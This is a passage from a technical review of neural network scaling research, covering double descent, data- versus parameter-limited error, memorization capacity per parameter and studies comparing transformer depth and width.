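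up to constants. This has the additive form from the opening section, but with exponents that follow from the data. The exponent of n is always smaller. In Sous and Winer's main example, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.3, so the exponents are 2.3 for N and 1.15 for n. Doubling the parameters of a parameter-limited network divides its error by 4.9, while doubling the samples of a data-limited one divides it by only 2.2.

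The two terms balance when N is proportional to n^(1/(α₁+1)), which is √n in the example. Doubling N therefore requires four times as many samples to keep the balance. A million samples contain about 1,770 different features, and a network with many more parameters than that gains almost nothing from adding more. The double descent peak lies at N = n in linear regression with dense features, but here it lies near N = K(n), or about 1,770 for a million samples, because the training examples vary in only that many directions.

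If α₁ is between −1 and 0, features occur often enough that rarity no longer matters. Both exponents are then α₁ + α₂ + 1, as in the linear models of Bahri and colleagues.

Sous and Winer proved the rate in n for networks with far more parameters than samples. The rate in N rests on a scaling argument that carries over a known result for dense features. Their simulations used 10,000 features and the same α₁ and α₂:

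| Network | Fitted exponent for n | Fitted exponent for N |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the linear network | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| Linear | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| ReLU, trained by gradient descent | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ReLU, solved exactly | 1.10 | 1.25 |

The exponents in the last column come from joint fits that also include simulations with dense features. The asymmetry remains with ReLU units but is considerably smaller, and the theory does not predict by how much. The networks in the N experiments had at most 256 parameters, and the first layer stayed fixed throughout. Sous and Winer list deeper networks and transformers, the type of network used in current language models, as future work.

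### From the models to practical networks

All of these models assume a power law instead of deriving it. Nguyen and Barbier motivate this assumption with the spectra of natural images and with word frequencies, but note that neither directly measures feature importance. The inputs are independent random numbers, the loss is squared error, and apart from one extension the networks have at most one hidden layer. The linear models also describe infinitely wide networks, a limit that is rarely reached in practice according to *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025). The quadratic network is a little closer to practice because the attention layers in transformers also multiply pairs of inputs, but Girardin and colleagues do not claim that its exponents carry over to realistic architectures.

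The models are still useful for checking measurements, because they link exponents that a developer can measure separately. Suppose that with plentiful data the error falls as N^(−1.5). The models then make different predictions for what happens when the data grow and the developer chooses the best N each time:

| Model | Error falls as | Best N grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dense features, no noise (Bahri and colleagues) | n^(−1.5) | n |
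| Learned features, noisy outputs (Girardin and colleagues; Nguyen and Barbier) | n^(−0.6) | n^0.4 |
| Rare features with α₁ = 1, no noise (Sous and Winer) | n^(−0.75) | n^0.5 |

In the middle row, an exponent of a for the parameters always implies an exponent of a/(a+1) for the samples, so the error never falls faster than 1/n, however fast it falls with N. The three papers behind the last two rows tested their predictions only on synthetic data, so it is unclear whether either row describes images or text.

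## Experiments that vary data and network size together

The solvable models give different predictions for how fast the best network size grows with the number of samples, and they have been tested mostly on synthetic tasks. Other researchers have measured the tradeoff between samples and parameters directly by training networks of many sizes, in most cases on varying numbers of samples.

### Oversized networks in the 1990s

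A common rule in the 1990s was that a network should have fewer parameters than samples. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, tested this rule on a task for which they knew a sufficient network size. They gave random weights to a network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units and recorded its outputs for random inputs. They trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on the resulting input-output pairs, without regularization. They gave each network 500,000 single-sample updates and averaged ten runs per size.

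| Samples, n | Hidden units with the lowest average test error | N | Samples per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 661 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 881 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 881 | 23 |

In experiments by Lawrence and colleagues, a network with 10 hidden units and 221 parameters could in principle have matched the target function exactly, but no network of that size learned to do so. Larger networks generalized better because they had lower optimization error. The researchers expected this advantage to vanish if the small networks trained perfectly. With 20,000 samples, it did shrink when they compared the best of the ten runs instead of the average. With 200 samples, networks of all sizes performed poorly.

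Lawrence and colleagues also trained networks to recognize ten people from 50 photographs. The largest network, which had 18,210 parameters, or 364 per training photograph, made the fewest errors on 50 other photographs, and doubling the training time changed little. They warned against concluding that oversized networks are always better.

### The slow decline past the threshold

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, measured the error far beyond the interpolation threshold. They trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They reduced each image to ten numbers that capture most of the variation between images. Training minimized a squared hinge loss and stopped when the loss reached zero or after two million steps. They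 trained 20 networks of each size from different random starting weights and tested them on 50,000 other images.

The test error rose to a sharp peak at the smallest size that could fit every training image, then fell slowly. For large N, this formula matched the decline:

$$\text{error rate} \approx 0.054 + \frac{6.4}{N^{1/2}} - \frac{49}{N^{3/4}}$$

The error was 6.6 percent at 100,000 parameters, 5.9 percent at a million and 5.6 percent at ten million. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of the 20 networks of each size, the error was almost flat beyond the threshold. Extra parameters therefore helped mostly by reducing the random variation between runs, which averaging also removes.

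Their explanation starts from the random initial weights, which cause two networks of the same size to give different outputs after training on the same data. In a wide network, these weights affect training mainly through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel adds up contributions from individual units, so with W units in each layer, its random variation is about 1/√W. Since N grows as W², this is about N^(−1/4), and the trained outputs vary by about the same amount.

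This variation shifts the boundary between "odd" and "even". If the average boundary is close to the best one, a small shift in either direction adds error in proportion to the square of the shift. The variation scales as N^(−1/4), so the added error scales as N^(−1/2). Bahri and colleagues' variance of 1/width implies the same rate. Averaging k networks divides the squared variation by k, and the measured extra error did fall as 1/k in a test with networks of about 16,000 parameters.

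The argument is an unproven scaling estimate. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponent instead of fixing it, the difference in error between single and averaged networks fell as N^(−0.42), where N is the number of parameters. The estimate also fails close to the threshold, where the network can only just fit the data and its outputs therefore become very large.

They repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found the threshold at 24 to 28 filters per layer. A filter is the convolutional counterpart of a unit.

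| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network with 40 to 64 filters per layer | 67–72% |
| Average of 20 networks with 40 to 64 filters | 80.5–80.7% |
| One network with 1,280 filters, the best single size | about 77.5% |

Twenty networks with 64 filters have far fewer parameters in total than one with 1,280. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed amount of computation, averaging several networks somewhat larger than the threshold works best. They kept the number of training samples fixed in each experiment, so the results do not show how this advice changes with more data.

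### When more data raised the error

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training samples, the network's width, the training time and the amount of label noise. They used convolutional networks, including ResNets, in which some connections skip layers, and transformers for translation. To add the noise, they replaced a chosen share of the training labels with random wrong ones, which stayed the same throughout training. CIFAR-100, in the table, is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

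| Task and network | Wrong labels added | Peak in test error as width grows? |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | none | no, a plateau |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5–20% | yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer convolutional | none | only when trained with Adam |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer convolutional | 10–20% | yes |
| CIFAR-100, both types | none | yes |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes |

Label noise raises the peak in test error, but the peak can occur without it. Nakkiran and colleagues see the noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the task and what the network can easily represent.

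Label noise, extra samples and data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images) also move the peak towards larger networks. Longer training lets a smaller network fit the data. The peak's location therefore depends on more than the number of parameters N, so Nakkiran and colleagues replaced N with effective model complexity, the largest number of samples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to the number of training samples n.

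Extra samples lower the curve of test error against network size and move its peak toward larger networks. For some convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with label noise, these effects cancelled, and four times as many images did not improve the test error. For some transformers the shift was the stronger effect, and training on 18,000 sentences gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. More data helped networks much smaller or much larger than the size at which they just fit the training set. A network that only just fits its training set may therefore improve with more parameters but not with more samples.

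Most of these effects disappeared when Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training at the best time. The exception was the ResNet on CIFAR-100 without label noise, which still had a peak. They never saw more data hurt performance with the best stopping time, though they knew of no reason why this could not happen.

The error can also peak and fall again during the training of a single network. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent wrong labels. The networks had about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million parameters, calculated from their layer sizes. All three eventually fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest showed a second fall in test loss, after about 7,000 epochs. The other two showed none even after a million epochs, although the middle one had 184 parameters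 per image. The networks differed in depth as well as N, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Whether the peak matters in practice

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the double descent peak has little practical relevance. Parameter count may be a poor measure of a nonlinear network's complexity, the peak should disappear under ordinary practices such as early stopping, and it generally does not appear in large sweeps of language models and image transformers. The paper also gives the counterargument that double descent has led to useful methods and to a reassessment of basic assumptions about deep learning.

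*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that double descent is about three decades old and also appears in linear models and random forests. It attributes the second descent to compressibility, with larger networks reaching a similar training error through solutions that have shorter descriptions. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports a result consistent with this explanation. After 90 percent of a network's parameters were pruned and the rest were retrained from their original starting values, its accuracy was within 1.15 percentage points of the full network's.

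There is a strong case that the peak in test error has little practical relevance for developers who regularize and have plenty of data. The case is weaker for someone who trains to completion on a small dataset with unreliable labels. Even without a peak, test error can plateau, so that an expensive second batch of data does not reduce it.

### How many bits a parameter can store

Language models do show a peak in generalization error when the dataset is small enough. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, located the peak by measuring how many bits a network can store. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so the number of bits saved by using the trained network to encode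 them measures how much it memorized.

As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Storing the parameters as 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, precision can fully replace width, but training used little of the extra precision here. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

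*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the measurement with 96 training runs, covering six widths with two random seeds per setting. Its capacity also grows almost in a straight line with N, but the slope is much lower:

| Estimate | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb in Lawrence and colleagues | 1.5 |
| Single-layer networks, in earlier work that Morris and colleagues cite | up to 2 |
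| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, straight-line fit | 0.78 |
| The same data, with the line forced through zero | 0.83 |

The smallest network in the 2026 sweep stored about 4,900 bits, which corresponds to roughly 5,400 parameters on the fitted line. The smallest network of Morris and colleagues had 80,000 parameters. Both experiments measure what a particular training recipe stores, so neither slope is a constant for all transformers. Developers can rely more on the proportionality between bits stored and parameter count than on the value of either slope.

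Morris and colleagues then trained on web text, which has patterns to learn. The test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the network's capacity, and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a network that can no longer store each sequence separately has to save space by using patterns the sequences share.

This would explain why large sweeps of language models show no peak. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, so it was trained on around 500 tokens for every bit of capacity. Its peak would occur with a dataset hundreds of times smaller.

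### Measured error surfaces

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, the error fell as a power of the number of samples. They searched for a good network at each data size, so their curves show the error only at the best network size.

Rosenfeld and colleagues trained networks on 42 to 49 combinations of sample count n and parameter count N for each of six image and three text datasets, using as little as 1/64 of the data and 1/4,096 of the parameters. They added a constant floor to the additive formula and passed the sum through a curve that levels off at the error of random guessing. In cross-validation, the formula's average relative error was below 1 percent, with a standard deviation below 5 percent. They also fitted the formula to only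 the ImageNet networks with at most 1/16 of the parameters and 1/8 of the images. Its predictions for all larger combinations were off by 4.5 percent on average.

Their ImageNet fit is

$$x = \frac{1}{n^{0.75}} + \frac{0.76}{N^{0.61}} + 3.63, \qquad \text{error rate} = 0.999\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+18.5^2}}$$

The constants give sensible errors if n is a fraction of the 1.2 million training images and N a fraction of the 25.5 million parameters in the standard network, ResNet-50. The 1 percent comparison then gives:

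| Images | Parameters | Fitted error | Saved by 1% more images | Saved by 1% more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 25.5 million | 27.9% | 0.036 points | 0.022 points |
| 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 42.7% | 0.030 points | 0.100 points |
| 150,000 | 25.5 million | 44.3% | 0.139 points | 0.018 points |
| 150,000 | 1.6 million | 56.0% | 0.110 points | 0.077 points |

The full network on the full dataset is slightly data-limited. With all the images, the savings in error from adding data and from adding parameters are equal at about 11.6 million parameters, and smaller networks are parameter-limited. The balanced N grows as n^1.23, so when the number of images doubles, balance requires about 2.3 times as many parameters. With unlimited images and parameters, the fitted error would still be 19 percent. Other networks have since achieved much lower error, so this floor is specific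 to the architecture and training recipe.

The fitted exponents do not match the solvable models. In those models the error never falls faster with n than with N, but in eight of the nine fits the exponent of n is larger. In the model of Girardin and colleagues, an exponent of 0.61 for N would imply 0.38 for n, about half the fitted 0.75. The comparison is loose, because Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted error rates and cross-entropy instead of squared error, and because part of a slow decline can be fitted as a constant floor. Still, the fits do not support the models' shared prediction that N needs to grow at most in proportion to n.

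Their formula also cannot represent a peak, because the error it predicts never rises. On one dataset, of still frames from videos, the error did rise slightly again in the largest networks.

A later experiment in Rosenfeld (2021), *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, helps interpret the parameter term. He split CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained a "teacher" network on one and had it label the other. He then trained "student" networks of seven sizes on subsets of the newly labelled half. The three smallest could not in general represent the teacher, and the four largest could. The error levelled off before the students reached the teacher's size, so the smaller students' limited capacity was not the main source of error. As in the 1996 experiments, a power law in N may partly describe how well networks train.

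### From data-limited to parameter-limited translation

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, followed this change over a thousandfold range of data. They trained English-to-German transformers with 170 to 800 million parameters on 500,000 to 512 million pairs of sentences. For one network size, with n in millions of pairs, they fitted

$$\text{loss} = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{n}+C\right)^{p}$$

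C depends on the size and shape of the network and falls as it grows. For a network with about 300 million parameters, the constants were α = 1.969, C = 0.057 and p = 0.285. The terms 1/n and C are equal at about 17.5 million pairs, where Bansal and colleagues place the transition:

| Sentence pairs | Loss | Loss after doubling the pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.41 | 1.21 | 14% |
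| 128 million | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2% |

With unlimited data the loss would be 0.87, and only a larger network could lower it further. The transition matches the 1 percent comparison exactly only if C is proportional to 1/N. If C falls more slowly, the network is still data-limited somewhat beyond 17.5 million pairs.

Videau and colleagues later fitted a formula of the same shape to language models.

The exponent p hardly changed between architectures or data sources. Hestness and colleagues had found similar exponents for translation with older recurrent networks, and about 0.1 for language modelling. In the data-limited range, halving the loss takes about 12 times as much data with an exponent of 0.28, and about 1,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.1.

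Data quality mostly changed the constants α and C. Removing poor sentence pairs from a web-crawled dataset lowered α from 2.50 to 2.13 with one filter and to 2.24 with another. In the data-limited range, the filters helped as much as using 1.8 and 1.5 times as much unfiltered data, respectively. Damaging the German side of a clean dataset raised C from 0.064 to 0.323, which moved the transition from about 16 million pairs to 3 million and raised the final loss. Replacing the English side with machine translations lowered the exponent from 0.27 to about 0.20, so the disadvantage of such data grows with n.

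At equal N, which architecture has the lower loss can also depend on the amount of data. Bansal and colleagues compared their standard network, which has separate parts for reading and writing, with a single-part network like those used for language models. On the fitted curves, the single-part network has the lower loss up to about 9 million pairs, and the standard network does better beyond that.

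### Where small sweeps differ from practice

The largest image dataset in these experiments had about 1.2 million samples, and many of the networks had more parameters than samples. The 8-billion-parameter language model that Morris and colleagues cite had almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Exponents fitted on small grids may not hold that far outside the range they were fitted on, especially since the Rosenfeld fits covered only a 32- to 64-fold range of data.

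Most sweeps also kept settings such as the learning rate fixed. Bansal and colleagues tuned these settings for one network on 2.2 billion sentence pairs and reused them for datasets thousands of times smaller. If the settings work poorly on small datasets, the measured loss on those datasets is too high and the fitted benefit of more data is too large. The fitted effect of the number of parameters, N, is also distorted when one learning rate suits some widths better than others.

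Finally, these experiments did not hold computation constant. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets for 4,000 epochs, which on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means processing 200 million images. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a fixed number of epochs for each dataset, so a network with twice as many parameters received about twice the computation. A developer with a fixed computing budget would have to train the larger network for less time, and the measured surfaces do not include the error added by shorter training.

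## Experiments on how to spend a fixed parameter budget: width, depth and shape

The measured error surfaces represent network size by a single number, the parameter count N. A developer who has chosen N must still divide the parameters between width and depth, and changing this shape can raise or lower the error even when N and the number of samples stay the same.

### Why equal parameter counts are hard to compare

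A transformer represents each token as a list of W numbers, and W is its width. Each of its L layers has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens and has four weight matrices with W² entries each. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It usually expands the list to 4W numbers and shrinks it back to W, which takes another 8W² weights. The whole network therefore has roughly

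$$N \approx 12\,L\,W^2 + 2VW$$

parameters, where V is the size of the vocabulary and 2VW counts the weights that turn tokens into lists and the final lists into predictions. With 50,257 tokens, 32 layers of width 4,096 come to about 6.9 billion parameters, and so do 64 layers of width 2,920. Doubling the depth costs less than a third of the width.

A deep network may need a different learning rate or different starting weights from a shallow one with the same number of parameters, because the gradient has to pass back through every layer during training. As in the sweeps over n and N, reusing one network's settings for all the others distorts the comparison. The two networks do about the same number of multiplications per token, but the deep one takes longer to run because its layers must run one after another. Theory doesn't settle the choice between them, since at equal N depth lowers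 the approximation error for smooth targets but raises the worst-case number of samples needed.

### Fully connected networks in eight shapes

Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2022), in *The BUTTER Zone*, trained fully connected ReLU networks in 483,000 different configurations, on average 24 times each. Their main sweep covered 13 tasks, 20 sizes from 32 to about 33 million parameters, and depths from 2 to 20. The tasks had between 240 and 105,908 examples, of which 80 percent served for training. At each size and depth they compared eight shapes:

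| Shape | Example of hidden-layer widths |
|---|---|
| Rectangle, with or without skip connections | 32, 32, 32, 32 |
| Trapezoid | 50, 40, 30, 20 |
| Exponential | 128, 64, 32, 16 |
| Wide first layer (2, 4, 8 or 16 times the others) | 64 to 512, then 32, 32, 32 |

Every network was trained for 3,000 epochs and its lowest test loss was recorded, so later overfitting did not count against a shape.

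The number of parameters had the strongest effect. Larger networks reached a lower test loss even far beyond the interpolation threshold, though the gains shrank. The distribution of units over the layers made almost no difference. Depth had a mild effect, with a flat optimum between three and seven layers. Deep, narrow networks did worst, while wide, shallow ones lost less accuracy. Repeated runs varied more in deep networks, and the range of sizes with erratic results shifted upward as depth increased. Deep networks may therefore need more parameters before they train reliably.

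The flat optimum summarizes results from tasks that favoured different depths. Very shallow networks generalized best on the MNIST digits, while deeper ones did best on a regression task with 48 inputs. The theorems on smooth targets favour depth when samples are plentiful, yet MNIST has 70,000 examples and the regression task has 15,000. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for this to count against the theory. Tripp and colleagues did not vary n within a task, so their data cannot show whether the best depth changes with n.

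### Widening a network without adding weights

Widening a network normally adds parameters, so a drop in error could come from either the width or the added parameters. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, separated the two by widening a network and permanently setting a random selection of its weights to zero, so that the number of remaining weights stayed the same. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. Width is the number of filters in the first layer, and the other layers grow in proportion.

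| Width | Dense network: weights | Dense network: accuracy | Sparse network: weights | Sparse network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.03% | – | – |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.11% | 11.7 million | 69.56% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.22% | 11.7 million | 70.02% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.91% | 11.7 million | 70.66% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.89% | 11.7 million | 70.53% |

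At width 181, the sparse network gained 2.6 points over the narrow one and the dense network gained 2.9, so width alone accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. At width 256, the sparse network had so few connections that its training and test accuracy both fell. Width helped most in small networks that could not fit their training set, but it also helped networks that could.

The same method helped much smaller networks. A dense network with one hidden layer and 3,970 weights has only five hidden units, and it classified about 90 percent of MNIST digits correctly. Networks with the same number of weights but 80 or 160 hidden units, and 3 to 6 percent of the connections, reached 96.3 percent. Widening also raised accuracy from about 90 to 92.7 percent when the hidden units were linear, and Golubeva and colleagues concluded that extra capacity cannot be the whole explanation. However,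 five linear units can vary the scores of the ten classes in only five directions, so widening such a network does add some capacity, which weakens this evidence.

Their own explanation concerns the network before training. Its kernel measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to two inputs, and as the network gets wider the kernel approaches a fixed limit. They conjectured that a network does best when its kernel is closest to that limit. For a network with d inputs, W hidden units and a fraction p of its weights left in place, the average squared distance is about

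$$\frac{1}{4d}\left[\frac14\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt p}-1\right)^2+\frac{d}{W}\left(1-\frac{1}{\pi^2}\right)\right]$$

The first term grows as each unit loses inputs, and the second shrinks as the number of units grows. If W × p is held constant, which fixes the number of weights, the distance is smallest near p = √(Wp/4d). For 784 pixels and as many weights as eight dense units have, the minimum is at about 160 units with 5 percent of the connections kept. In a test with 2,048 MNIST digits, networks with that many weights were most accurate at about the width where the distance was smallest. For the network with 3,970 weights, the formula gives about 125 units, between the two best measured widths.

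This formula does not include the number of samples, so it gives the same best width for a given N at any n. Golubeva and colleagues did not test this by training the same set of networks on different amounts of data. Sparse networks also saved no computation on 2020 hardware and software, which processed zeros like any other weights.

Redesigning the feed-forward part of a transformer can also change width without changing parameter count. Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, replaced the usual expansion with an "hourglass", a stack of small blocks that each shrink a wide list of numbers and expand it again. A standard feed-forward part of width 512 has 2 × 512 × 2,048 weights, about 2.1 million. Four hourglass blocks that each shrink a list of 2,048 numbers to 128 have the same number of weights. Their design also lets attention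 work on a shortened list.

*Rethinking the shape convention of an MLP* (2025) had already tested hourglasses in fully connected networks on generative tasks, and they beat the standard shape at a given complexity. As N grew, the best designs became deeper, with wider skip connections and narrower middles. Golubeva and colleagues had tried something similar in ResNet-18, narrowing every other layer and widening the rest, and gained almost nothing. They kept the depth fixed, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

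### Two transformer studies with opposite advice

Two studies from 2026 compared transformers of equal size and came to nearly opposite conclusions. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues trained 152 shapes at 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 to 50 million. The networks read text one byte at a time, so the vocabulary had only 256 entries and nearly all parameters were in the layers. The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out text for some of the depths.

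| Layers | N = 1 million | N = 10 million | N = 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.673 | 1.333 | 1.270 |
| 5 | **1.557** | 1.156 | 1.045 |
| 10 | 1.574 | 1.140 | 1.023 |
| 20 | 1.668 | **1.138** | 1.016 |
| 32 | not trained | not trained | **1.013** |
| 64 | not trained | not trained | 1.016 |

At 50 million parameters the best network had 40 layers. A curve fitted to all 152 shapes puts the best depth at

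$$L^* \approx 5.3\left(\frac{N}{10^6}\right)^{0.46}$$

and the best width then grows roughly as N^0.27. Ten times as many parameters would call for 2.9 times the depth but only 1.9 times the width.

The exponent of 0.46 is less certain than it seems, because the loss is almost flat around the best depth. At 30 million parameters, every depth from 10 to 64 layers came within 0.010 of the best loss. Knowing the network's shape also reduced the average prediction error for budgets left out of the fit only modestly, from 0.084 to 0.070. At the two smallest budgets, some depths received up to a fifth less training text than others. At 0.6 million parameters, the three-layer network did best, but the networks with four to six layers had trained on 18 percent less text.

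In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) give the opposite advice, that width should grow much faster than depth. They trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and state that, for a computing budget C, the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. They report a loss of 2.417 for a network with 64 layers and 2.298 for one with 32. This difference of 0.12 nats means that the deeper network gave the correct token about 11 percent less probability on average.

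The results give two parameter counts for the deep network, 6.38 billion and 7.08 billion, and about 6.9 billion for the other network. The width in the training log matches the lower count. Even so, size explains little of the difference in loss. If the loss falls with parameter count N as N^(−0.076), as Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models in 2020, 7 percent fewer parameters would raise it by only about 0.013.

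Fahim and Karim attribute the loss to gradient starvation. After 1,000 training steps, they found that gradients shrank exponentially from the last layer to the first, but more slowly in wider networks. Layers far from the output would then learn too little to justify their parameters.

Fahim and Karim derived the exponents 0.12 and 0.34, rather than measuring them, by minimizing an additive loss formula under a computing budget, with the penalty for excess depth set to zero. Depth and width appear in that formula only as LW², so it can determine the best N but not the best shape. Inserting their constants into their final expressions also gives an exponent of 0.28 for both depth and width, which doesn't match the reported values.

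The claim that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep is similarly fragile. It relies on the rule that the best depth for a network of width W is about 2.43 ln W, which the paper fitted to networks up to 1,536 wide and applied to a width of 12,288. The paper's gradient measurements fit a different formula, 2.06·W^0.44, much better. By this formula, the gradient at GPT-3's width falls to 37 percent over about 130 layers.

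### Whether the two studies can be reconciled

The two designs compare as follows:

| | Sun and colleagues | Fahim and Karim |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at equal N | 12 budgets with 7 to 17 shapes each | 5 shapes at 1 billion, 5 at 3 billion, 2 at 7 billion |
| Vocabulary | 256 bytes | 50,257 tokens |
| Training text per parameter | 96 bytes from 1 million parameters up, 200 or more below | about 20 tokens at 7 billion |
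| Runs per shape | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 at every depth | 0.0003, with other values tried only at 16 layers |
| Best depth found | 5 layers at 1 million, 20 at 10 million, 40 at 50 million | 24 layers at 1 billion, 40 at 3 billion, 32 at 7 billion |

The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement. English text has around four bytes per token, so 20 tokens per parameter is about 80 bytes, close to the 96 that Sun and colleagues used.

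The measured growth in depth is also more similar than the stated exponents suggest. Fahim and Karim's best depth rose from 24 to 40 layers between 1 and 3 billion parameters, or about N^0.5. This is a rough estimate because they trained only five depths at each of these sizes. At 7 billion parameters they trained only two, so the best depth could be below 32 layers or between 32 and 64.

The two studies favor very different depths. Extrapolated to 1 billion parameters, the formula of Sun and colleagues gives about 126 layers, but Fahim and Karim did best at that size with 24, and their 80-layer network had a loss 0.16 higher. Fahim and Karim's rule limits a network of width 268 to about 14 layers, but with 30 million parameters Sun and colleagues did best at that width with 32. Following the rule would have made the result of Sun and colleagues only slightly worse, since their networks with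 12 and 16 layers were within 0.01 of the best.

Both studies found a wide range of depths that work about equally well, but the two ranges lie at very different depths. Byte-level networks may need more layers because they first have to assemble letters into words, though neither study tested this. The training recipe is another likely cause of the difference. A learning rate that suits 16 layers may be too high or too low for 64, and Fahim and Karim acknowledge that methods for stabilizing deep networks could raise their critical depth. According to Sun and colleagues, a 2025 method called CompleteP, which adjusts initialization and training settings to depth, can change how efficient deep networks are. They also cite Gemstones, a suite of models that Sean McLeish and colleagues released in 2025, as evidence that recommendations fitted to experiments depend on architecture and training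 choices. Until someone tunes the settings separately for each depth across this range of sizes, neither formula is a safe guide for model sizes outside those used to fit it.

### What extra layers contribute

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a language model's loss depends on its number of parameters N and hardly at all on its shape. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) argued that this is only partly true. In their theory, attention networks have two regimes: adding layers helps more than using the same parameters to add width while the network is shallow for its width, but this advantage disappears once it is deep for its width. The width at the boundary between the regimes grows exponentially with depth, so the best depth grows only as the logarithm of the width. Earlier experiments had shown an advantage for depth up to six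 layers and none beyond. Levine and colleagues found both regimes in deeper networks too, up to 48 layers.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, instead found that the loss due to limited depth falls as a power law. They split the parameter term of the usual additive formula into a width term and a depth term:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_W}{W^{0.98}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{1.2}} + \frac{c_n}{n^{0.30}} + \text{floor}$$

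The exponents come from a fit to about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models, which DeepMind trained in 2022. The fit's average error was 0.4 percent, though it used seven free constants. The exponent for depth has an uncertainty of 0.3, so it is consistent with 1.

To explain an exponent of 1, they considered whether layers build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or each make a noisy attempt at the same task. In existing language models, nearly all middle layers changed the list of numbers representing a token by similar small amounts, and the changes became smaller as depth grew. Successive changes also pointed in almost unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path. If L layers each contribute an independent error of size 1/L, the combined error is about 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of that error, which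 gives 1/L. Geiger and colleagues found the same averaging when they combined separately trained networks.

Liu and colleagues checked the argument on small networks that imitated a 128-layer teacher network. When the teacher's layers had unrelated weights, the fitted exponent was close to 1. When the layers were all identical, so that the teacher followed a smooth path, the exponent rose to 3 after full training. The evidence is indirect, and Liu and colleagues say other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

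The two power laws determine the best shape. Suppose the width term falls as W^(−b) and the depth term as L^(−a), while N is proportional to LW². Sun and colleagues showed that the loss is then lowest when

$$L \propto N^{\frac{b}{2a+b}}, \qquad W \propto N^{\frac{a}{2a+b}}$$

If a and b are both 1, depth and width each grow as N^(1/3), and the whole parameter term falls as N^(−1/3), close to the 0.34 that the Chinchilla researchers had measured for N. To get the depth exponent of 0.46, a would have to be about 0.6 times b, meaning that extra layers reduce their share of the loss more slowly than extra width reduces its share. The proposals differ widely for larger networks:

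| Source | Depth grows as | Depth after a 100-fold increase in N |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | logarithm of width | 1.3 times, starting from a width of 1,000 |
| Fahim and Karim, stated exponents | N^0.15 | 2 times |
| Liu and colleagues, with both exponents equal to 1 | N^0.33 | 4.6 times |
| Sun and colleagues | N^0.46 | 8.3 times |

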